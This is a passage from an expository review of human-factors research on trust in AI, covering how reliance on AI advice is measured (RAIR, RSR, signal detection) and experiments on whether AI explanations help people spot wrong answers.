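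None of these scales can show directly whether trust is calibrated. A trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a system's accuracy of 80 percent, because they have no common unit. Researchers can get around this by asking people how accurate they think the system is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked this of 240 people who used a scripted AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy for each task.

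The researchers compared each change of belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. For example, someone might expect 70 percent accuracy as firmly as if they had already seen 7 right answers out of 10. If the AI then gets 5 of the next 10 right, they should lower their estimate to 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, which would mean 65 percent in this example. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A person who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy at travel planning. Lee and See would call this poor functional specificity, and a questionnaire about "the system" as a whole cannot detect it.

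### Workload ratings and secondary tasks

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight.

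Suppose a person supervising an automated car rates mental demand at 30, physical demand at 5, time pressure at 10, performance at 20 (where higher is worse), effort at 35 and frustration at 40. The plain average is 23. If the person chooses mental demand five times, effort four times, frustration three times, performance twice and time pressure once, the weighted score is 31. Many researchers skip the weights, so readers need to check the scoring method before comparing studies.

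A single workload rating covers the whole task, so an hour of waiting and ten frantic seconds can produce a modest score, even if the outcome depended on those ten seconds. A low score isn't always a good sign, since the operator in Tempe would probably have given one.

A secondary task measures workload as it happens. For example, a driver might have to press a button whenever a small light comes on, every few seconds, while giving priority to driving. If the presses slow from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds when the dashboard starts showing warnings, the warnings are probably taking up attention, even if the driver wouldn't report it afterwards. The inference fails if the driver neglects the road to watch for the light. A secondary task can also miss demands that don't compete with it, so listening for a tone may reveal little about how busy someone's eyes are. Secondary tasks are especially awkward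 in studies of monitoring, because responding to a light every few seconds makes the supervisor's job less monotonous.

### Tests of mental models

Researchers often test people's mental models by showing them a new case and asking what the system will do with it. They score the prediction against the system's actual output, not the correct answer, so someone with a good mental model should also predict the system's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment on whether people can learn to predict an AI's answers, and link that ability to better decisions about when to rely on the AI.

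Scores for how well people predict an AI's answers need a baseline. If a person and an AI independently give the same answer to 66 percent of yes-or-no questions, a person who knows nothing about the AI can predict 66 percent of its answers by giving their own. The test has to include enough cases where the two differ, particularly cases that the AI gets wrong.

Researchers can also ask people to explain the system as if to a new colleague, and compare the explanation with a list of what users need to know. This can expose a mistaken mental model that still produces correct predictions. On an ordinary day, an operator at Three Mile Island could have correctly predicted that the relief valve's light would go out, while wrongly believing that the light showed the valve's position.

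Asking people to explain how a system works is a tougher test of understanding than asking them how well they understand it. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices after trying to explain them. Explanations are still an imperfect measure, because some people know more than they can put into words and others make up a theory on the spot when asked for one.

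### Deciding twice

Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by having people decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, first from the text alone and again after seeing the AI's verdict, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The AI was normally 86 percent accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them enough mistakes to study, but it also made the AI much less accurate than the original.

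The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. The table lists them using Schemmer and colleagues' terms, with example counts for an imaginary person who answers 100 yes-or-no questions.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Not counted |
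| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Not counted |

Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their own answer. The remaining cases give two ratios:

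- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with the person wrong and the AI right that end with the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with the person right and the AI wrong in which the person holds firm.

In the example, the person and the AI are both right on 58 questions and both wrong on 8. Only the person is right on 12, and only the AI is right on 22. Working alone, the person would score 70 percent and the AI 80 percent. After seeing the advice, the person switches in 18 of the 22 cases where the AI is right, but holds firm in only 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. The person never changes an answer that the AI shares. The results are:

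- RAIR = 18 / 22 = 0.82
- RSR = 3 / 12 = 0.25
- Final accuracy = 58 + 18 + 3 = 79 percent
- Agreement with the AI = 58 + 8 + 18 + 9 = 93 percent

Accuracy can improve even when a person relies on an AI inappropriately. Here it rose from 70 to 79 percent, but accepting every recommendation would have scored 80. The person corrected 3 of the AI's wrong answers but replaced 4 of its right answers with wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and AI together do better than either would alone, and this pair did worse than the AI alone.

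People with the same accuracy can also differ in how they respond to advice. A second person with the same first answers might switch in 11 of the 22 cases and keep the first answer in 10 of the 12. That person also ends with 79 percent accuracy, but has a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.83. A hospital might be content with either person's accuracy, but would need to warn the first about accepting wrong advice and encourage the second to accept advice more often.

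Agreement is even less informative. Of the 93 answers that match the AI's, 66 matched before the person saw any advice. The person switched to the AI's answer on the other 27, and 27 switches could have produced a final accuracy anywhere from 73 to 87 percent, depending on which answers changed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also measures accuracy on just the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This excludes the 66 initial matches, but both people in the example get 21 of the remaining 34 cases right, so the measure still can't distinguish them.

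### Telling good advice from bad

RAIR and RSR each depend on both how willing a person is to take advice and how well they can tell whether it is right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to advice. Accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, so the hit rate equals RAIR and the false alarm rate equals 1 minus RSR.

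To calculate sensitivity, written d′, researchers convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve, and subtract. The person in the example has a hit rate of 0.82 and a false alarm rate of 0.75:

d′ = z(0.82) − z(0.75) = 0.908 − 0.674 = 0.23

A d′ of zero would mean that a person accepted right and wrong advice equally often. The first person's d′ is close to zero, so this person can barely tell right advice from wrong. The second person, who had the same final accuracy, has a d′ of about 0.97, four times as high. Response bias, written c, is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed. It is −0.79 for the first person, who leans heavily towards accepting advice, and 0.48 for the second, who leans towards rejecting it.

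Adding RAIR and RSR gives another check, which needs no z-scores. The sum is exactly 1 for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, and exceeds 1 only if the person can tell the difference. In the example, the sum is 1.07.

This check casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the high RSR in the hotel review experiment as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Participants who saw advice without explanations had an average RAIR of 30 percent and an RSR of 72 percent, which add up to about 1. They switched to the AI's answer in about 30 percent of the cases where it was right and 28 percent of those where it was wrong, so they were mostly just sticking to their own answers. Their first answers were only 55.5 percent accurate, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

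Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance in more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. The pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, with a clear bias against advice, even though the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

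People in these experiments were therefore unlike the eager switcher in the example, but the method may be part of the reason. Schemmer and colleagues warn that giving an answer first prepares people to judge the advice and may anchor them to their own view. A doctor or clerk who sees the AI's answer straight away may be far more likely to accept it. Researchers can't calculate RAIR without a first answer, although Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating it from data on people who worked without advice.

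Sensitivity and bias call for different remedies. Training or different wording might change how willing people are to accept advice, but for someone with a d′ of 0.23, no level of willingness would raise accuracy noticeably above the AI's own 80 percent. The distinction can also show what a new design feature does. For instance, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) detected no difference between the effects of explanations on following right advice and on following wrong advice.

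Berger and colleagues prefer a method that doesn't require people to judge advice. A person and an AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When they simulated this with the existing data, in all ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But it needed the second person in up to 49 percent of cases, which many employers could not afford.

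### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on which of the eight outcomes count as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found three competing views. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, in which people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues' approach, known as the appropriateness view. The other two took the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on a person helps or harms the final decision.

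The choice of view changes the measured reliance rates. Under the traditional view, the person in the example followed wrong advice in 17 of 20 cases, an over-reliance rate of 85 percent, and rejected right advice in 4 of 80, an under-reliance rate of 5 percent. Under the appropriateness view, over-reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent, and under-reliance is 4 out of 22, or 18 percent. Two studies could therefore report under-reliance rates of 5 percent and 18 percent for identical behaviour.

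Another drawback of the traditional view is that, for yes-or-no questions, it classes every outcome with a right final answer as appropriate, so the share of appropriate outcomes equals final accuracy, 79 percent in the example. Its advantage is that researchers can use it when people see the advice from the start. The dominance view keeps all eight outcomes, but its names are confusing. It calls the 18 good switches "beneficial over-reliance", although most people would say that the person did the right thing.

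Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. Nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Sensitivity depends on knowing something about the subject. A dermatologist might reject wrong advice about a mole that an online volunteer would accept, and has more at stake than a volunteer earning a few cents. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies measured one-off interactions, so they show little about how reliance changes over weeks of use.

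The studies also paid little attention to understanding and workload. Four asked participants to rate how well they understood the advice, and five asked them to rate mental demand. Without better measures, researchers can see that someone accepted wrong advice but not whether the person misunderstood the AI, was too busy to check, or trusted it too much.

### When trust and reliance come apart

A trust questionnaire cannot replace measuring reliance directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. People who say they rely on an AI tend to follow it more, but a designer could not safely predict one user's behaviour from that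 user's answers.

Some people rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching staff but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Eight students' accounts of their own habits can't show how common this is, but a more accurate AI or a better warning might not change how much people use AI to avoid embarrassment.

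In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of whether they accepted its output, ahead of confidence in their own ability. These participants had no teacher to avoid and little to gain except a right answer. They also estimated the AI's accuracy, which is more closely related to the decision to accept its output than a general feeling of trust is. Together, the studies suggest that trust predicts reliance best when people are free to act on it and researchers ask about the specific task.

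Even when trust affects reliance, more trust isn't necessarily better. In the hotel review experiment, participants who reported more trust corrected more of their own mistakes (a higher RAIR) but also gave up more of their right answers (a lower RSR), although both effects were small. In signal detection terms, trust seems to have changed their bias, with no sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad.

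Combining trust and reliance in one score is therefore risky. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimated a user's trust during a conversation and compared it with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. If the gap was too large, the chatbot showed a warning and changed how the language model responded. About 85 percent of the trust estimate came from whether the user accepted or rejected answers, and the rest came from the user's own ratings. One of Pal and colleagues' students, who doubted the AI but used it constantly, would have appeared to trust it. After 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that a system should judge calibration from the underlying evidence rather than by subtracting one summary score from another.

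### Is trust the right target?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argue that researchers should stop using trust calibration as a general goal for AI-assisted decisions. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures nothing went wrong, because the recommendation was correct and the hiker relied on it.

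Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration makes three assumptions that hold only in what decision theory calls small-world problems, where people know the options and what could happen, even if they are unsure of the odds. It assumes a right answer against which to judge the AI, a standard that stays the same during the interaction, and a settled question. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options or consequences, or even what they want. For example, an AI that helps someone choose a career may change what that person wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice.

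Benk and Sokol also see relying on an AI as only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject a recommendation leaves out these choices, which they think are often the difficult part of the decision.

Defenders of calibration can reply that many dangerous decisions have right answers. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was open, the sensors on both 737 MAX aircraft were wrong, and there was a woman in the road in Tempe. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems like these. Larger problems also contain well-defined questions. A person choosing a medical treatment may have no single right answer, but can still ask whether the AI has quoted a survival rate correctly.

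Lee and See's account of trust can also explain more of the hiker's mistake than Benk and Sokol allow, because it includes the purpose of a system and the specificity of trust. A hiker with well-calibrated trust would believe the tool about distance but not assume that it had accounted for shelter. On this reading, the problem is with experiments that reduce trust to accepting or rejecting an answer, and better measures could fix it.

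*In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 paper, distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the person's strategy. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time, with no means of checking it, has a sound strategy even when the advice is wrong. RAIR and RSR are based only on the outcome, so that case would count as over-reliance if the person's own first answer had been right. Other researchers have used statistical decision theory to define the best possible use of advice and compare people's actual use with it. Benk and Sokol respond that this still requires someone to specify the options and the value of each result beforehand.

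That answer is convincing for open-ended decisions, and Raees and Papangelis likewise note that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer. However, it is no reason to abandon RAIR and RSR for a medical classifier or a fraud detector. Benk and Sokol would judge open-ended decisions by how well people framed the problem and whether they chose a suitable strategy, but they offer no tested way to score either. They also acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

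## AI explanations: users were expected to trust more accurately once shown reasons

In the hotel review experiment, people could barely tell an AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. An obvious remedy is to show them the AI's reasons, an approach researchers call explainable AI. The argument is that a doctor who can see why a program called a mole malignant will accept the answer when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. The approach goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and became a formal field after 2016, when DARPA, a US military research agency, began a programme to fund it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) identifies calibrating users' trust as the main goal under DARPA's framework.

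Showing users an AI's reasons makes their trust more accurate only if they study each explanation and use it to judge the answer, and if explanations for wrong answers look different from those for right answers. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### What an explanation shows

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide, with help from an AI, whether book reviews were mostly positive or negative. The AI wrongly called one review positive, with 62.7 percent confidence. The screen highlighted the review's most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button. Because the AI's confidence was low, the screen also highlighted the most negative sentence as a counter-argument.

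One of the researchers had chosen those sentences. For other participants, a program called LIME chose short phrases. LIME repeatedly deletes words from a review, records how the AI's answer changes, and estimates how much each word contributed. If the AI's probability for "positive" usually falls from 0.63 to 0.50 without the word "gripping", that word gets a large weight.

Explanations like these are feature-based, because they weigh the parts, or features, of the case. An example-based explanation would show earlier reviews that had influenced the AI's answer, with their labels, so that readers could compare them with the new review. Bansal and colleagues considered examples better suited to images, since readers of a text have to work out for themselves what it has in common with the examples.

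Neither kind of explanation shows directly whether the answer is right. A highlighted sentence shows what contributed to the AI's answer of "positive", but the reader still has to work out whether the reviewer liked the book. The relief valve's light at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness, because it showed only the command sent to the valve and not whether the valve had closed.

### Developers explaining to developers

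Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, accused researchers in their own field of building explanations for themselves. They adapted this criticism from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had argued that programmers who control design make products that suit themselves. To check it, they reviewed 23 papers on the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI and judged 17 to be on the subject. Eleven of the 17 cited no behavioural research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, 4 used data from behavioural studies.

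Miller and colleagues acknowledge that one workshop's reading list is weak evidence, but they also identified a specific point the field was missing, which is that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. "He was hot" doesn't answer that, because it is a reason to do either. Likewise, a nurse may want to know why a device graded a patient's eye disease as 3 and not 2, and a picture with the important areas highlighted may not answer that question.

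Miller and colleagues wanted designers to learn from research on the explanations people prefer. But that research also shows that people favour simple explanations even over more probable ones, and that the truth of the stated cause is not their main concern. A designer who follows these preferences may therefore produce explanations that are more persuasive but do not make mistakes easier to spot.

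In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written policy would make developers consider their users. The participants were 194 graduate students on a software and machine learning course, most of whom had work, internship or research experience. Each spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary device that screens diabetic patients for eye disease. The explanations were a handbook for the nurses or volunteers who operated the device and a handout for patients about their own result.

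The researchers judged that 88 percent of the explanations required expertise in machine learning. Nearly half of the handouts included images with highlighted areas but didn't explain what the highlighting meant. One student printed the numerical weights for the top row of pixels. The policy asked for plain language, and its longer version specified an eighth-grade reading level, but only four handouts met that standard. Changing the policy's length or stated purpose made little difference. In a second experiment with 70 of the students, grades depended on complying with the policy. Compliance improved, and more students described how the device fitted into a nurse's or patient's situation, but the explanations were just as hard to understand.

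One student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". The complaint has some merit, because the students had no nurses or patients to consult. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves and did not test them with the intended readers. The experiment therefore shows what developers produce when a policy is their main guidance, which is probably common outside large companies.

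### When the AI was wrong

A well-written explanation could still fail to make users' trust more accurate. The best-known experiments on this question appeared between 2018 and 2022 and used simulated AI or models far weaker than today's. Their technology is outdated, but they mainly tested how people read explanations, which a better model doesn't change by itself.

Earlier studies found that people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these studies, the AI did better alone than with a person. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, so the studies could not show that explanations improved anyone's judgement.

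Bansal and colleagues chose problems on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants in the review tasks earned bonuses for accuracy above 90 percent, so they could not earn one by simply copying the AI, which was right 84 percent of the time.

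On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate. With the AI's answer and its confidence, they reached 89 percent, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation left them at 88 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations also brought no significant gain on the other two tasks, even when a human expert had written or selected them.

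The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations seem to have made people more inclined to accept the AI's advice but no better at judging its quality. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people working alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

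Showing people the whole model did not help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a simple formula that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same prediction for all but one apartment.

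People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing its predictions, so by one common test they had a better mental model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although following them would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total, which made the estimated price much too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to find the mistake, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see it. A repeat of the experiment with prices closer to the US norm gave the same result.

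The other two experiments suggest why. People who made their own estimates before they encountered the formula were better at correcting its mistakes. In the final experiment, seeing the formula was hardly a disadvantage once a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The formula had apparently given people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange floor plan, although designers had assumed that extra information could do no harm.

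Expertise in machine learning may not protect people from such mistakes. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used tools for interpreting models, including SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of a prediction. According to Afroogh and colleagues' summary, even trained professionals can misread the tools' charts and trust them too much. This counts against the idea that explanations fail only because developers write them for other developers.

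### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse explanations individually. Careful analysis takes effort, so people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and act on that. An explanation may make the AI seem more competent just by being there.

Cognitive forcing, a possible remedy from medicine, interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. A doctor might have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Research on diagnosis suggests that these steps work better than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

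Buçinca and colleagues adapted the technique for AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each. One group worked without the AI. Two groups saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The remaining three groups each had a form of cognitive forcing:

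- They decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations straight away, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose the design its customers preferred could easily pick the one that left customers most exposed to the AI's mistakes.

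The benefit of cognitive forcing was greater for people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that it also made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers. That looks like another change of bias, this time away from the AI. Cognitive forcing may still be worthwhile where wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. In 2026, researchers tested it with physicians.

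### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is avoidable. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, often without realising it. An explanation will reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the whole task.

The reasoning is easier to see in a simplified calculation. Say a right answer is worth V points to someone and the AI is right with probability a. Accepting its answer without checking is worth aV on average. If checking costs c points of effort and always leads to the right answer, it is worth V − c. Checking therefore pays only when

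c < (1 − a) × V

With V = 50 and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 10 points. The table applies this limit to three mazes, using invented costs.

| Task | Cost of checking without an explanation | Cost with one | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, route drawn on it | 4 | 3 | Check either way |
| Large maze, route drawn on it | 30 | 6 | Check only with the explanation |
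| Large maze, route written out in words | 30 | 25 | Accept the answer either way |

An explanation changes whether people check an AI's answer only if checking would otherwise take more effort than they are willing to make, and the explanation reduces the effort below that limit. People can check easy tasks without help, and they will not use an explanation that takes nearly as much work as the task itself.

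Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, they followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Explanations that drew the route made no difference to over-reliance on the small mazes but reduced it on the largest, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes but did not find one.

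In later studies, over-reliance fell more when explanations took less effort to understand and when right answers earned larger payments. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

The formula also implies that people have little reason to check a very accurate AI. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, the limit falls from 10 points to 1, and none of the checks in the table is worth making. The operator in Tempe faced a similar calculation because the car almost never needed her. Skipping the check may be reasonable for the person doing the work but unacceptable to whoever the mistake harms, because they put different values on V. A hospital that wants its staff to check a very accurate classifier has to make checking extremely easy or give them a stronger reason to do it.

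### Does effort explain the conflicting results?

The effort of checking an answer explains several of the earlier findings quite well. Highlighting a sentence in a book review saves little work, because the reader still has to look at the rest to know whether that sentence is typical. Participants took only about 17 seconds per review, so there was little time to save. Cognitive forcing also fits this explanation, since a 30-second wait removes much of the time people save by accepting an answer at once. People who enjoy thinking find checking less of a burden, which would explain why they benefited more.

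The idea that explanations take too much effort to use accounts less well for the results that got worse. If effort were the only problem, people should have ignored the explanations and accepted as many wrong answers as before, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they accepted more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, which fits these results better. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

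The calculation describes someone who chooses whether to check, but in the apartment experiments, the people who saw the formula seem not to have noticed that there was anything to check. A single sentence about the unusual floor plan helped them, even though it didn't make the arithmetic easier.

The idea that explanations reduce over-reliance when they save enough effort may also explain too much. Whenever an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, as on the medium mazes, one can say afterwards that it didn't save enough effort. Unless researchers measure the effort involved beforehand, the idea is as hard to disprove as "complacency". The study of what people would pay for explanations partly provides such a measure.

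Effort is a good guide to whether people will look at an explanation, but what they conclude depends on what the explanation can reveal. The route through the maze was unusually revealing because it crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong, which anyone could recognise. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations to guarantee this, but LIME and SHAP don't guarantee that an explanation will expose a wrong answer.

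### The evidence in 2026

Newer evidence is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and counted 7 in which a design change had a positive effect, 5 in which it had a negative one, and 6 with no explicit effect. The count includes changes other than explanations and ignores the size of the effects, so it can't settle whether explanations help. But designers can't assume that a feature added to improve reliance will do so.

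One such feature is a plain statement of the AI's limits. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, broadly representative of the population by age, sex and region. Each person looked at 15 images of skin lesions, along with an AI's scores for how likely melanoma was and how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

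Before they began, one group of participants saw no example predictions. A second group saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer a great deal.

The fifth group, which learned that a slight blur could change the AI's diagnosis, rated its trust in the AI at about 73 out of 100 on average, against 67 for the group that saw no examples. This does not show that the warning raised trust, because the fifth group also saw examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning, and trust did not differ significantly between those two groups. Ventura and colleagues also compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The fifth group's calibration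 differed significantly from that of the group without examples on only three of them.

People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 images. This is less surprising given that only the researchers knew which predictions were right, so participants had little to calibrate against. The experiment measured trust but not reliance, because participants made no diagnosis of their own. It is fair evidence that a warning at the start does little by itself, much like the warnings Volvo's drivers received before they hit the obstacle.

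Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that the whole field rests on five false assumptions:

- Users always need, or benefit from, an account of the algorithm before they can trust an AI.
- AI reasons in much the same way as people.
- Both people and AI form knowledge largely by computing it from data.
- An AI can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by human experts.
- Explanations calibrate users' trust.

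Their evidence against the last assumption relies heavily on Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognise the bias, which counts against the assumption, although the bad advice alone could have caused the fall.

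Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify an AI's performance instead of explaining it to users. They point out that doctors have prescribed paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification would give people a better idea of how far to trust a system in general, but not of whether a particular answer is wrong. A doctor who knows that a classifier is right 95 percent of the time still has to identify the other 5 percent, which is the problem explanations were supposed to solve.

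They also argue that a simpler copy of a model cannot explain it. If the copy is completely faithful, the original was already simple enough to understand, and if it is not, the copy itself needs explaining. But an explanation can be useful without describing how a model works. The route drawn on a maze does not show how an AI chose the exit, yet it helped people because it let them check the answer.

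### What an explanation would have to let people do

Explanations can help users judge when to trust an AI only if wrong answers come with visibly worse explanations than right ones. For example, an AI might answer 100 questions and get 80 right. If its explanations look convincing for 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, a reader will see 88 convincing explanations, and 72 of those answers (82 percent) will be right. Of the 12 answers with unconvincing explanations, 8 (67 percent) will be right. The reader therefore learns almost nothing from judging the explanations, and would still be right more often by accepting the unconvincing answers than by rejecting them.

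Now suppose that the AI is no more accurate than before, but only 10 percent of its wrong answers have convincing explanations. Answers with convincing explanations are then right 97 percent of the time, and answers with unconvincing ones are right 31 percent of the time. A reader who accepts the answers with convincing explanations and questions the others is relying on the AI appropriately.

Some existing methods fall well short of helping users trust more accurately. Afroogh and colleagues describe a program that had to explain why an image of a dog should be labeled "husky", and then why it should be labeled "flute". It highlighted almost the same parts of the image both times. A developer comparing the two explanations could learn something about the method, but a user who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

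The user also needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad explanation. Everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall, but few patients know which marks on a retina indicate disease. Experts have that knowledge, but an explanation may show them only what they have already seen. A map that highlights a lesion on a mammogram adds no information if the radiologist has already found the lesion and is deciding whether to take a biopsy.

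A person who rejects an AI's answer still has to find a better one. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is partly why explaining the two most likely answers did not improve accuracy. The explanations made people more doubtful when the AI's confidence was low, but may not have helped them solve the problem themselves.

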